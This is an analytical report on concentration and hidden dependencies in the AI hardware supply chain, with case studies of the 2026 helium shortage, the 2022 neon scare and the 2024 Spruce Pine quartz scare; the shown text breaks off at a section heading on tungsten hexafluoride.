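# Hidden dependencies in the AI supply chain and what they mean for governing AI

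## How AI depends on its suppliers and how fragility is measured

Companies train and run modern AI models on large numbers of specialised processors that work together in data centres. These processors and the computing power they provide are called compute. No company makes its compute from start to finish. An AI developer buys or rents processors that one firm designed and another manufactured, with memory from a third, and each of those firms depends on suppliers of machines, chemicals and metals. This network of firms is the AI supply chain. A supplier's tier is its distance from the buyer. Tier-one suppliers sell directly to the buyer, tier-two suppliers sell to tier one, and so on back to the mines that produce the raw materials.

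A chokepoint is a step in the AI supply chain that few suppliers can perform and that buyers cannot quickly work around. Many other steps have plenty of suppliers, so a buyer who loses one can turn to another. An earthquake or a trade dispute at a chokepoint can delay all the AI development that depends on it. A government with authority over a chokepoint can also influence who gets to build AI, and on what terms.

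### From quartz to the power grid

An AI processor starts as quartz, which smelters turn into silicon metal. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected market shares for most of the steps from there to the finished AI model, and puts China's share of the world's silicon metal at 87%. Five firms sell about 90% of the wafers, the polished silicon discs on which chipmakers print circuits. The chip industry also needs other metals, some in tiny amounts. China mines about 79% of the world's tungsten and makes about 99% of its raw gallium, a by-product of refining aluminium ore. China began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned gallium sales to the United States in 2024.

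Nvidia, an American company, supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the processors that do most AI work. It designs them with specialised software, and the three largest vendors of that software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, hold 74% of the market. Nvidia then sends the design to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms. The largest foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. Taiwan makes 92% of the most advanced logic chips, according to a 2021 report, but that estimate may be out of date. TSMC prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which expose the wafer to light of very short wavelength. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells these machines. Foundries also use gases such as helium, which had a supply shock in 2026.

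The processor needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so it sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all of the world's HBM. Advanced packaging then joins the memory and processor into one working unit. TSMC also does about 90% of this packaging, mostly with a process it calls CoWoS. Accelerators therefore depend on TSMC for both fabrication and packaging, and a second foundry would remove only the first dependency.

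The finished units go into servers, which go into data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google earn 63% of cloud infrastructure revenue. The last input is electricity, where the bottleneck is the grid rather than a single firm. A new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, up from less than two years in 2008. Data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and are projected to use between 6.7% and 12% in 2028.

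### Putting the steps on one scale

Economists measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares:

$$HHI = 10{,}000 \times \sum_i s_i^2$$

Here $s_i$ is supplier $i$'s market share as a fraction. A monopoly scores 10,000. Four equal firms score 2,500, because each contributes 10,000 × 0.25², or 625. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score. American competition agencies treat a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800, a threshold equivalent to between five and six equal firms.

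Akimitsu scored the steps of the AI supply chain on this index as of July 2026. The figures vary considerably in quality, so the table gives the basis of each.

| Step | Leading share | HHI | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 | Proxy: traffic on one routing service |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | Proxy: revenue instead of installed compute |
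| Design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | Market-research estimate |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | Market-research estimate |
| Cobalt refining | 79% (China) | 6,241 | Leading share squared |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | Leading share squared |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 | Leading share squared |
| Graphite processing | 93% (China) | 8,649 | Leading share squared |
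| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | US Geological Survey estimates |
| EUV machines | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | True by construction: there is one seller |

In Akimitsu's reading, concentration is mild among AI models, which regulators and journalists scrutinize most, and severe among physical inputs. The claim about physical inputs is solid. Packaging scores 8,100, which is TSMC's 90% share squared. That score leaves out the shares of TSMC's rivals, but the omission makes little difference, because even a single rival holding the remaining 10% would raise it only to 8,200. EUV lithography scores 10,000 because ASML has no competitor.

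The lower half is less reliable. The score for models uses data from a single day, 20 July 2026, on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many different models. It leaves out anyone who opens a chatbot directly. Chinese developers' open models drew about 66% of OpenRouter's activity that month, which probably reflects the sort of customer who shops around more than AI use in general. An index based on the number of important models each organisation released is even lower, about 490 for 2025, but it counts a model with a few thousand users the same as one with hundreds of millions. An index based on revenue or total users might well be much higher than 1,150.

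The table's scores for packaging and memory measure concentration among firms, while its scores for minerals measure concentration among countries. China's 99% share of gallium may belong to several competing producers, who could not easily raise prices together. The country score instead measures exposure to a government, which matters because one export ministry can stop all their exports at once. Counted by country, even the model layer scores about 5,500, because nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese.

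### What the index leaves out

The formula uses only market shares at one moment. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), a chokepoint's power also depends on the cost of switching, the time a buyer needs to qualify a new supplier's product, inventories, and the time needed to build new capacity. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) cites an OECD warning that overall market shares can understate dependence on particular inputs that are hard to replace.

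In Akimitsu's material, cobalt refining scores 6,241 on the index and tungsten production scores 6,242, but cobalt is easier to replace. Battery makers can do without it, and cobalt-free designs took more than 55% of the electric-vehicle battery market in 2025. The known substitutes for tungsten only reduce the amount a product needs.

Gallium scores far worse than tungsten, but its supply could be expanded sooner. Producing more gallium doesn't require a new mine, because Western refineries already process about a third of the world's alumina, the intermediate stage between ore and aluminium, and let nearly all the gallium in it go to waste. They could recover it by adding equipment to plants that already run. A new tungsten mine takes something like a decade or more from discovery to first output, if it follows the usual course for hard-rock mining. Akimitsu therefore lists tungsten, but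 not gallium, among the inputs with no short-term engineering fix.

### Why a cheap input can stop production

Inputs like gallium make up a tiny part of what a chip costs, and it is tempting to conclude that they cannot matter much. The arithmetic of cost shares explains why they can. Let $C$ be the cost of making one unit of a product, $p$ the price of an input and $x$ the amount of it that each unit uses. The input's share of cost is

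$$\theta = \frac{p\,x}{C}$$

and a 1% rise in the input's price raises the cost of the product by $\theta$ per cent.

The danger in a cheap but necessary input is losing the supply, and its price is a poor guide to that danger. Suppose a chip costs $1,000 to make, including $1 for a necessary gas. If the price of the gas triples, the chip costs $1,002, an increase of 0.2%, or less if the factory finds a way to use less gas. No buyer would change plans over that. But if the gas does not arrive, the factory can't make any chips, whatever anyone is willing to pay.

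Electricity is a partial exception because its price does reach the user. It is the largest single cost of running an AI model once the hardware is in place. But it is a small part of the full cost of a data centre, including hardware, and there too getting a grid connection is a harder limit than price.

Low prices also help concentrate production. A new refinery for a minor metal earns little, and its investors must expect the dominant producer to cut prices until the newcomer fails. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each stopped making gallium when cheaper Chinese material became available. Each exit made sense for the firm, but together they left the market to China.

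The best evidence that spending is a poor guide to risk comes from outside AI. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes a computer model of Ford's suppliers, developed with the carmaker over three years. It found no correlation between what Ford spent at a supplier's site and the profit it would lose if that site shut down. One of the larger risks was a low-cost sensor that Ford's purchasing staff had largely overlooked. Cheap parts were also the hardest to protect, because a customer who spends little is in no position to demand that the supplier keep a second factory.

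### How long a buyer can last

The method that Simchi-Levi and colleagues used at Ford provides two measures that cover most of what HHI misses. Time to survive is how long a buyer can keep producing from stocks, recycling and other sources after a supplier stops. Time to recover is how long it takes to restore or replace the lost supply. Production falls only if time to recover is longer than time to survive, and the shortfall lasts for the difference between them.

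In the simplest case, the first quantity is the stock divided by the rate at which it is used up. A factory with 60 days' worth of a gas in its tanks and no other source can run for 60 days. If recycling and a second supplier can cover half its use, the tanks last 120 days, after which the factory runs at half speed. If the original supplier's plant needs 200 days to reopen, the factory runs at half speed for the last 80.

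Ford needed a more elaborate model, which removed each supplier site in turn for as long as its time to recover and then searched for the response that minimised lost profit. Ford could move stocks, shift orders and idle some plants to keep others going. Lost profit was $\sum_j f_j l_j$, where $l_j$ is the number of vehicles of type $j$ that Ford fails to deliver and $f_j$ is the profit on each. For every type of vehicle, production, stock and lost sales together had to cover demand over the whole outage. The model did not require estimates of how likely a fire or flood was, which are mostly guesswork.

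A disruption at 2,773 of the 4,534 sites would have caused no loss, while a disruption at any of 408 others would have caused a very large one. Many suppliers had a time to survive of less than a week. The team also noticed that suppliers tend to be optimistic about how fast they could recover, but a buyer can calculate time to survive from its own records and so knows which suppliers' estimates it needs to check.

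Two cautions apply when using this approach for AI. Ford's program could allow for several firms losing the same supplier at once, but a company analyzing only its own supply chain will usually assume that its backup sources are available. When a chokepoint fails, all its customers turn to the same backup at once. The Ford study also worked mainly with tier-one sites, although up to ten tiers separate the company from its raw materials. In 2011, the loss of a tier-two supplier to flooding in Thailand forced Ford to stop worldwide production of one of its most profitable product lines.

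### Why the dependencies stay hidden

Many companies, like Ford, know little about their lower-tier suppliers. In McKinsey's *Supply chain risk pulse 2025*, a survey of 100 companies, 95% knew about risks at their tier-one suppliers, but only 42% knew about risks at tier two or beyond. Some lacked the staff or software to trace these risks. Others had tier-one suppliers who did not want to introduce customers to their own sources, understandably, since customers might then go to those sources directly.

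Many American companies do not know where the chips in their own products were made. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Publishes Assessment on the Use of Mature-Node Chips* (2024) reports a survey of companies that sell goods containing older types of chip. According to the full assessment, about 44% could not tell whether any of those chips came from Chinese foundries, 38% knew that some did, and 17% could say that none did. The companies answered under a law that lets the government compel replies, so those that said they could not tell probably did not know.

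Hidden tiers matter most when suppliers that look separate share a source. A data-centre operator who buys accelerators from both Nvidia and AMD has two suppliers at tier one but only one at tier two, because both designers have TSMC make their best chips. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* concludes that diversification has to be checked stage by stage, since a second designer adds little security if both use the same foundry, packaging line or memory maker. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) for accelerators would improve as AMD gained customers, but the exposure to Taiwan would not change.

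Disruption at a shared lower-tier supplier may also take time to affect the companies that depend on it. Hur and Samtani (2026), in *Predicting the Financial Impact of Supply Chain Risk*, used a network of 15,186 companies to forecast the revenue, inventory and profits of 116 semiconductor firms. Their model was more accurate than the alternatives they tried, and its advantage in predicting profits was larger two quarters ahead than one. This is only weak evidence that shocks spread slowly, because the test covered six quarters and the model's design already assumed that a tier-two shock arrives a quarter late. Their account of the recent AI boom is more convincing. Demand for AI processors first strained foundries and packaging, and within two to three years the shortage had moved to memory.

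### A map of 9,700 organisations

Companies do not know their own lower-tier suppliers, so researchers have tried to reconstruct the network from public documents. The largest attempt is *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026). The team began with 36 providers of large AI models, including OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral. They searched the web for each provider's partnerships, deals and investments, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. A language model then read more than 13,000 documents and listed every relationship it found, with its type and direction. The result covers about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after the team dropped those that appeared fewer than three times. The team checked 50 entries by hand. They found 45 correct on every field and one with a wrong status, and could not check the sources for the other four.

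In this network, the top tenth of companies take part in about 80% of the relationships. Cen and colleagues also computed an HHI, which runs from 0 to 1, and found the most concentration in compute and hardware (0.054), followed by models (0.036). These figures are not comparable with Akimitsu's because they are based on documented relationships, not sales, so a small consulting contract counts as much as a billion-dollar chip order. The team concludes that concentration has been rising even as the network grows, and two of its three measures support that. However, the third measure, the number of equal actors that would give the same HHI, also rose, which means less concentration, so the trend is less clear than the conclusion suggests.

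To look for chokepoints, the team grouped organisations that deal mostly with one another into clusters, then counted each organisation's links to other clusters. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia had the most. In the compute part of the network, Nvidia had 165 such links, followed by AMD with 48. TSMC ranked eighth with 27, and ASML was not in the top ten.

That last result shows the limits of counting links, which favors companies with many partners and can miss a chokepoint that has only a few. TSMC and ASML are the two firms whose loss would do the most damage to chip production, yet they rank low because they have few customers and seldom issue press releases about them. A separate calculation that used the direction of supply placed TSMC furthest upstream of all the larger actors.

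The starting list skews the map in the same direction, because the searches began with model providers. Coverage is densest around them and thins out towards the makers of machines, gases and metals, where Akimitsu's scores are highest. The map also leaves out private contracts, documents behind paywalls and most sources in languages other than English. It is good evidence of who invests in whom and who rents compute from whom, but it is little help in identifying which obscure supplier could halt a chip factory. A firm's absence from the map is not evidence that the firm is unimportant.

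### Weakness and leverage

A chokepoint makes buyers vulnerable and can give whoever controls it leverage, the power to change what others do by granting or refusing them an input they need. The standard account is *Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019). The paper argues that traffic in global networks ends up running through a few hubs, because newcomers attach themselves to whoever is already well connected and large providers get cheaper and better with experience. Businesses build the hubs for efficiency, and governments later discover that they can use them as leverage. This challenges an older view that trade makes countries depend on each other, so that coercion hurts both sides and loses its point.

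A state can use a hub in two ways. It can collect information from what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard can watch everyone. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Either way, the state needs legal or physical authority over the hub, and domestic laws and agencies that let it act. In their first case, SWIFT, the Belgian-based network that carries payment messages between banks, the United States and its European allies together could both collect information and cut others off. In their second, the internet, American authorities could compel companies to hand over data but had no institutions for cutting other countries out.

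Farrell and Newman tested the theory on finance and data, and mention supply chains only in passing. They exclude ordinary commodities with many sellers. The steps with scores near 10,000 look much more like hubs than commodities, so the theory plausibly applies to them too. One complication is that authority over the AI supply chain is divided among the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and China, and a state that controls one chokepoint is a customer at the others. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* makes this point about American chip designers, who need Asian factories, which need foreign machines, whose makers need specialised parts from several countries. The older school was therefore partly right, because a country that refuses an input invites a refusal in return.

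Leverage also weakens over time as the target finds alternatives. Britain dominated the undersea telegraph cables before the First World War, and Germany responded by developing wireless. How quickly leverage weakens depends on the same two quantities that Ford's engineers needed, which are how long the target can survive without the input and how long it takes to find or build another source. A refusal to supply hurts the target only from the end of the first period to the end of the second. If a government withholds an input for which its rival holds two years of stock, and the rival can build a replacement in eighteen months, the rival never runs short and the government loses a customer.

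## Helium in 2026, and the earlier neon and quartz scares

In 2026 a war in the Persian Gulf took about 30% of the world's helium supply off the market within days, and most of it had still not returned by November. Chip factories cannot work without helium, but they kept running. They also kept running through two earlier scares, over Ukrainian neon in 2022 and North Carolina quartz in 2024. These three episodes are the best evidence for the view that warnings about obscure inputs are overblown. Whether they support that view depends on why the factories kept running and whether the same reasons would hold next time.

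### What helium does in a chip factory

Chipmakers build a circuit by laying thin films of material on a wafer and etching away the parts they do not want. A single wafer may be etched hundreds of times. Temperature affects the shape that etching leaves, so a wafer etched at 150°C would come out different from one etched at 100°C. Factories therefore blow helium across the back of each wafer to draw heat away, as Scientific American's *The AI boom is dangerously dependent on helium* explains.

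Chip factories have other uses for helium. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* lists cooling EUV machines, carrying reactive chemicals while films form, and finding leaks in vacuum chambers, where helium atoms slip through holes too small for other gases. An executive at Polar Semiconductor, a Minnesota chipmaker, estimated that 40% to 50% of the machines in a chip factory use helium, according to 凤凰网's *美伊冲突以来，氦气价格已翻三倍* (2026).

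Helium conducts heat about six times as well as nitrogen and eight times as well as argon, and it does not react with anything on the wafer. Hydrogen conducts heat slightly better but burns, while neon is inert but conducts heat less well and costs more. Because helium is already more expensive than the common industrial gases, factories that could use nitrogen or argon switched long ago, and the remaining uses are those where nothing else works. Chipmakers can't easily change helium suppliers either, because each new supplier's gas has to pass months of purity checks. Yet helium makes up less than 1% of the cost of a processed wafer.

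Helium is also hard to produce on demand and to store. Almost all of it is a by-product of the much larger natural gas business, so its output follows gas production rather than the price of helium. Most of it travels as a liquid at −269°C, in insulated containers that cost about $1 million each and hold it for 35 to 48 days before it warms up and escapes.

### The loss of Qatar's output

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and attacked Ras Laffan, the gas complex that makes all of Qatar's helium. Qatar's state gas company stopped production on 2 March and declared force majeure on 4 March, which released it from its contracts. Iran struck again on 18 and 19 March, causing damage that the company expected to take years to repair (Chan, 2026, *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*).

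Qatar produced 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, second only to the United States with 81 million. The shutdown stopped nearly all of Qatar's production, but the lasting damage was much smaller. The company said the March strikes would cut its yearly helium exports by 14%, a little under 5% of world supply. The closure of the strait caused the rest of the loss. Qatar ships its gas by tanker, and when tankers can't leave, the storage tanks fill and the gas plants shut down, which halts most helium production.

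Many reports treated the two losses as one. *Helium demand balloons as Mideast supplies deflate* (Krugel, 2026) cites an estimate of three to five years for the repairs, which readers could easily mistake for three to five years without Qatari helium. Most of the output could return much sooner if ships could pass safely. Phil Kornbluth, a consultant quoted in nearly every report on the subject, said in October that the shortage would likely end if the strait opened. Recovery may take longer than that suggests, since in the spring he had expected at least two more months of disruption after a reopening.

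Other governments then held back their own helium. Russia, another large producer, imposed temporary export controls in April to protect its domestic supply, while Ukrainian attacks on Russian energy sites reduced output further. On 10 July China banned helium exports with immediate effect. According to Caixin's *China Bans Helium Exports as Global Supply Crunch Hits Chipmaking Gas* (2026), the ban was meant to protect Chinese manufacturers and hospitals from the effects of the war and the Russian controls.

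China has little helium of its own, and its commerce ministry gave its dependence on imports as the reason for the export ban (MOFCOM, 2026). Liu reports in *Medical scans and chips* that more than 83% of China's supply comes from abroad. China can make about 1.2 million cubic metres a year of the very pure grade that chipmakers need, equal to 0.6% of world helium output. Unless Chinese traders had been re-exporting a good deal of imported gas, the ban took little off the world market. It matters more as a second case, after Russia's, of a government keeping a scarce gas at home.

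The US Department of Energy added helium to its list of critical materials on 23 October. St. John (2026), in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*, explains that the listing makes more federal financing available to producers and brings closer government monitoring. The listing adds no helium in the short run. It also reverses earlier policy. The US Geological Survey had dropped helium from its own list of critical minerals because domestic supply seemed secure, and in 2024 the government finished selling its national helium stockpile in Texas to Messer, a gas company.

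By then some ships were moving again, and Sergie (2026), in *Qatar is ramping up liquefied natural gas exports as prices surge*, counted at least 20 shipments of Qatari gas through the strait since early September. But Cyprus Mail's *Qatar LNG exports remain severely disrupted despite recovery in Gulf oil shipments* (2026) still described the trade as severely disrupted on 12 October. Reports differ on how much helium has come back. According to the Chinese account, production partly restarted in the second half of the year, while Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), published on 6 November, counts the whole 30% as cut off.

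### What people expected and what happened

Early reports warned that the loss of helium could soon disrupt chipmaking. In March, Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock* described a deadline within days, and a second article on the same site said chip factories would feel the loss within weeks. Richard Brook, a helium consultant, thought chipmakers could store about six weeks' supply. DW's *Iran war triggers helium shortage, hits semiconductor supply* (2026) described a possible shortage of advanced chips that would force companies to scale back data centres.

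The specialists quoted in these articles were often calmer than the headlines. The two-week clock came from Kornbluth's remark that gas distributors would have to start moving their equipment around if the outage lasted that long, not from a prediction that factories would stop. He expected the initial scramble to be the worst part, and he and others thought a full crisis unlikely because chipmakers would get high priority for supplies.

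In *The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update*, written for the research firm TechInsights, Hutcheson found no measurable effect on the chip industry's sales or production ten weeks into the war. The clearest cost was at GlobalFoundries, an American foundry that had moved early to shore up its supplies. It expected to lose about half a point of margin in each remaining quarter of 2026, or $5 of profit on every $1,000 of sales. Hutcheson was assessing his own forecast, since he had predicted in March that the industry would cope, but the company statements he relied on are public.

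The evidence for the following months is similar but thinner. Petroni and Orru, in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, reported in late June that TSMC expected no significant impact and that the European chipmakers Infineon and STMicroelectronics had seen none. At the end of July, Wang (2026), in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*, found that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad disruption. The only evidence for November is a chemistry professor's remark in the Marketplace article that she had not heard of any plant closing. Companies have reason to reassure investors, and Samsung and SK Hynix declined to discuss their helium stocks in March. But a stoppage at a large chip factory would soon affect deliveries to its customers, so one is unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

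Buyers did pay more for helium. Spot prices, which apply to gas sold outside long-term contracts, had doubled by 21 March and tripled by mid-October, according to CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues* (2026). Spot sales make up only about 2% of the market in normal times, so contract prices are a better guide to what chipmakers pay. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas company, raised its helium prices by more than 30% on average from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026).

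Smaller firms may be having a harder time. Polar buys helium from three suppliers, and one of them has restricted Polar's allocation. In June, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, was still describing helium as an overlooked bottleneck for AI chips (Zafar, 2026, *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June*). Intel gets most of its helium from American sources, and Hutcheson thought it was arguably the best-prepared chipmaker.

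### Why the factories kept running

Before the war, the helium market had a surplus that Kornbluth put at about 15% of supply, so a 30% loss left a net shortage of about 15%. Chipmakers avoided most of that shortage because other users went without. Gas companies allocate scarce helium by importance, and hospitals and chip factories rank far above party balloons. Chipmakers can also outbid nearly everyone else, since the price of helium hardly affects the cost of a chip.

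Estimates of the chip industry's share of helium demand range from 10–15%, for advanced chips, to about a quarter. If the share is a quarter and chipmakers get all the helium they ask for, the 15% shortage would fall entirely on other users, who would have to cut their use by a fifth. That would hurt laboratories and welders, but chip factories could keep running.

Stocks gave the gas companies time to rearrange deliveries, which they needed because about 200 of the world's roughly 2,000 helium containers were stuck in the Gulf. After the pandemic, chipmakers had increased their helium stocks from a few days' supply to much more. Firstpost cites supplier reports of four to six months' inventory at Samsung and SK Hynix, and SemiMedia's *South Korea sees helium supply stable through June despite concerns* (2026) reports that South Korea's stocks would last at least until the end of June. These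 figures are consistent with each other and far above the six weeks that Brook estimated.

Gas companies also keep helium underground in salt caverns. Linde, the largest of them, opened one in Texas in 2025 with room for more than 3 billion cubic feet, or about 85 million cubic metres. When full, it could replace Qatar's output for about 16 months. Nobody has published how full it was when the war began, but Air Products said that drawing on its own cavern nearby had let it keep serving customers.

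Recycling makes any stock last longer, because a factory that reuses its helium has less to buy and so less to lose. Suppose a factory uses $U$ units a month, recycles a fraction $r$ of them, and loses a fraction $f$ of the gas it normally buys. A stock of $S$ units then lasts

$$T = \frac{S}{f\,(1-r)\,U}$$

months. Take a factory that uses 100 units a month, recycles 85 and buys 15. If it loses a third of its purchases, it is short of 5 units a month, and a stock of 30 units lasts six months. Without recycling it would buy all 100 units and lose 33, and the same stock would be gone in 27 days.

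Qatar has a third of the world helium market, but some buyers relied on Qatar much more heavily. The table shows the same example worked out for two of them.

| Share of purchases lost | Stock lasts, recycling 85% | Stock lasts, no recycling |
|---|---|---|
| One third (Qatar's share of world supply) | 6 months | 27 days |
| 65% (South Korea's share from Qatar) | 3.1 months | 14 days |
| 88% (Taiwan's share from Qatar) | 2.3 months | 10 days |

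The South Korean figure comes from the country's trade association. The Taiwanese figure comes from *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) and covers all rare gases, not just helium. Hsiao found that Taiwan's dependence on Qatar had risen from 46% four years earlier. Firstpost instead reports that about 30% of Taiwan's helium comes from Qatar and another 30% from the United States. If Hsiao's figure is closer to the truth for helium, Taiwan's chipmakers relied on their stocks and recycling much more than their public statements suggested.

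Hutcheson reports that TSMC recovers 80% to 90% of the helium it uses on site. With a third of purchases lost, the 30-unit stock lasts four and a half months at 80% recovery and nine months at 90%. But TSMC may be unusual. Scientific American quotes a materials consultant who says chip factories do not use closed-loop recycling, because the gas was always cheap enough to vent. Samsung has a recovery system and is extending it, so he can't be right about every firm, but he may well be right about most. If so, the six-month case describes TSMC and perhaps a few others, and the 27-day case is closer to the rest of the industry.

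The remaining buffer was American gas, which replaced much of what Asia had lost. US helium exports rose 70% after the war began, according to the Chinese report. Wang (2026) reports in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* that by mid-July the three big Asian chipmaking economies were importing more of their noble gases, including helium, from the United States than from anywhere else. This shift was quick for an industry that needs months to approve a new supplier. Chipmakers probably managed it because they buy from international gas companies that already drew on several countries, so much of the switching could happen within existing contracts.

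### Neon in 2022

The older lithography machines that print most layers of most chips get their light from lasers filled with a gas mixture that is more than 95% neon. Neon comes from air, as a by-product of making oxygen for steelworks. Before 2022, Russian steelworks supplied much of the crude neon, and companies in Ukraine purified it.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the two main neon purifiers, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, shut down. Reuters calculated that together they made between 45% and 54% of the world's semiconductor-grade neon, a larger share than Qatar has of helium. Analysts estimated that chipmakers had enough neon in stock to last between a few weeks and about two months. Nobody could say when the plants would reopen, so these estimates suggested stoppages at chip factories by early summer, during a chip shortage that was already holding up car production.

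Prices rose several times over, but no major chipmaker reported stopping production for lack of neon. This was partly because the industry had adapted after 2014, when neon prices jumped about 600% as Russia annexed Crimea. Some chipmakers had found additional suppliers, and laser makers had cut the amount of neon their machines use. ASML said in 2022 that it got less than 20% of its neon from Ukraine. Chinese producers raised their output to fill part of the gap. Demand for chips also fell sharply in the second half of the year, and the shortage turned into a glut.

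This time, buyers did change their behaviour. Tom's Hardware reports that the episode led South Korea to diversify its supply and start producing these gases at home. SK Hynix announced in October 2022 that 40% of its neon came from domestic producers and that it planned to reach 100% by 2024. But the fix did not extend to helium, which steelworks cannot supply. Four years after war disrupted its neon supply, South Korea still got 65% of its helium from a single exporter.

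### Quartz in 2024

Wafer makers melt purified silicon in a quartz crucible and draw a single crystal from the melt. An impure crucible would contaminate the silicon, so its inner surface requires quartz much cleaner than the ordinary kind that smelters turn into silicon metal. Most of the world's supply of this quartz, commonly estimated at 70% to 90%, comes from around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, a town of about 2,000 people. Two companies, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, mine there.

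Hurricane Helene dropped about two feet of rain on the town in late September 2024. Both companies stopped work on 26 September, and flooding cut off power, roads and the railway. Commentators warned that the whole chip industry and solar panel makers depended on one flooded valley. This was potentially the worst of the three scares, because no other source could have replaced one that large.

The outage was short. The mines and plants had suffered little damage, and Sibelco restarted production on 10 October, two weeks after the storm. The Quartz Corp resumed in the following weeks. It had said that stocks at its other sites and further down the supply chain were enough to prevent a shortage, and wafer production continued as before.

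Buyers seem to have changed much less after the quartz scare than after the neon one, probably because the problem passed before they needed to. The most visible move came from the Chinese government, which in April 2025 classified high-purity quartz as a separate mineral and announced deposits in Henan and Xinjiang. The hurricane may not have had much to do with this, since China was already looking for a domestic source. It takes years to confirm that a new deposit is usable, and crucible makers are cautious about what they put in contact with molten silicon.

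### Overblown or lucky

Hutcheson attributes the results to the skill of supply-chain managers, whom he calls the best in the world. He has a point, since chipmakers had stocks, second suppliers and in some cases recycling equipment in place before they needed them.

But each episode also involved luck. Helium had a 15% surplus when the war began. Neon demand fell along with chip demand a few months after the invasion. At Spruce Pine, the flood spared the plants. The quartz case supports the optimists least, because the industry had to wait only two weeks and never had to show that it could manage without the mines. If the flood had wrecked both plants and rebuilding them had taken a year, the industry could not have bought the same quartz elsewhere at any price.

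A factory that got through the spring by drawing on its inventory has less for the next disruption, unless it has since restocked. Suppliers were still drawing on underground reserves in October, seven months into the war, and the surplus that halved the shock in March is gone. Nobody publishes how much helium is left in the caverns, so it is hard to tell how close they are to running out. Spot prices roughly suggest that this is not about to happen. In October they were between $600 and $1,200 per thousand cubic feet, well above where they started but below the earlier peak of more than $2,000.

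The switch to American helium has made supply more concentrated. Based on 2025 production by country, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for helium was around 3,000 before the war. Without Qatar, and with other countries' output unchanged, the American share rises from 43% to 64%, which alone puts the index above 4,000. Wyoming makes about 20% of the world's helium, most of it at one plant. Asian chipmakers have therefore replaced much of their dependence on one industrial site in Qatar with dependence on a much safer one in Wyoming that also has no backup.

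New sources of helium will be slow to add supply. Companies are developing projects in Wyoming, Minnesota and the American Southwest, but Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026) reports that they struggle to raise money because they have no revenue yet. Canada has a fifth of the world's helium reserves but only about 2% of production, and it has no plant that can liquefy the gas for long-distance transport. EconoTimes' *U.S. Adds Helium to Critical Materials List Amid Supply Constraints* (2026) lists limited refining capacity and slow permits among the Department of Energy's reasons for the October listing. If the strait reopens, prices will fall and many of these projects will no longer be economically viable, as happened to the gallium producers outside China.

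The physical supply of helium is still not chipmakers' main worry. If the industry uses a quarter of world output, it needs about 48 million cubic metres a year, and the United States alone produces 81 million. Even if Wyoming's output stopped while Qatar's was still missing, about 89 million would remain worldwide. That would be enough for chips as long as gas companies were free to sell to the highest bidder, but balloons, welding and much scientific research would suffer badly, and hospitals would have to compete for liquid helium.

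That condition is less safe than it was. Russia and China both stopped or limited exports in 2026 to protect users at home. The United States is also short of helium, and it now lists the gas as critical and monitors the supply more closely. Andrei Quinn-Barabanov, a supply-chain analyst at Moody's, expects Washington to keep exports going because it has a huge interest in stable chip supplies, and nothing so far suggests otherwise. Still, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan now get their largest share of helium from the United States, which has used export controls on chips for years. Chipmakers got through the loss of Qatari helium by outbidding other buyers, but that would not help them if Washington refused an export licence.

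## Tungsten hexafluoride and China's cut-off of Japan

Chipmakers can't outbid a government that withholds a material. From February to April 2026, China exported no high-purity tungsten powder to Japan, where two companies use it to make tungsten hexafluoride, a gas that chip factories use to make wiring. Together, the two companies supplied about a quarter of the world's output of the gas. In June, news sites in several countries reported that both would permanently stop making it on 1 July, though at least one of the companies had told investors the opposite. Nobody has documented any lost chip production. But the dispute roughly tripled the price of the gas, even though its buyers in South Korea and Taiwan had no part in it.

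### How the gas becomes wiring

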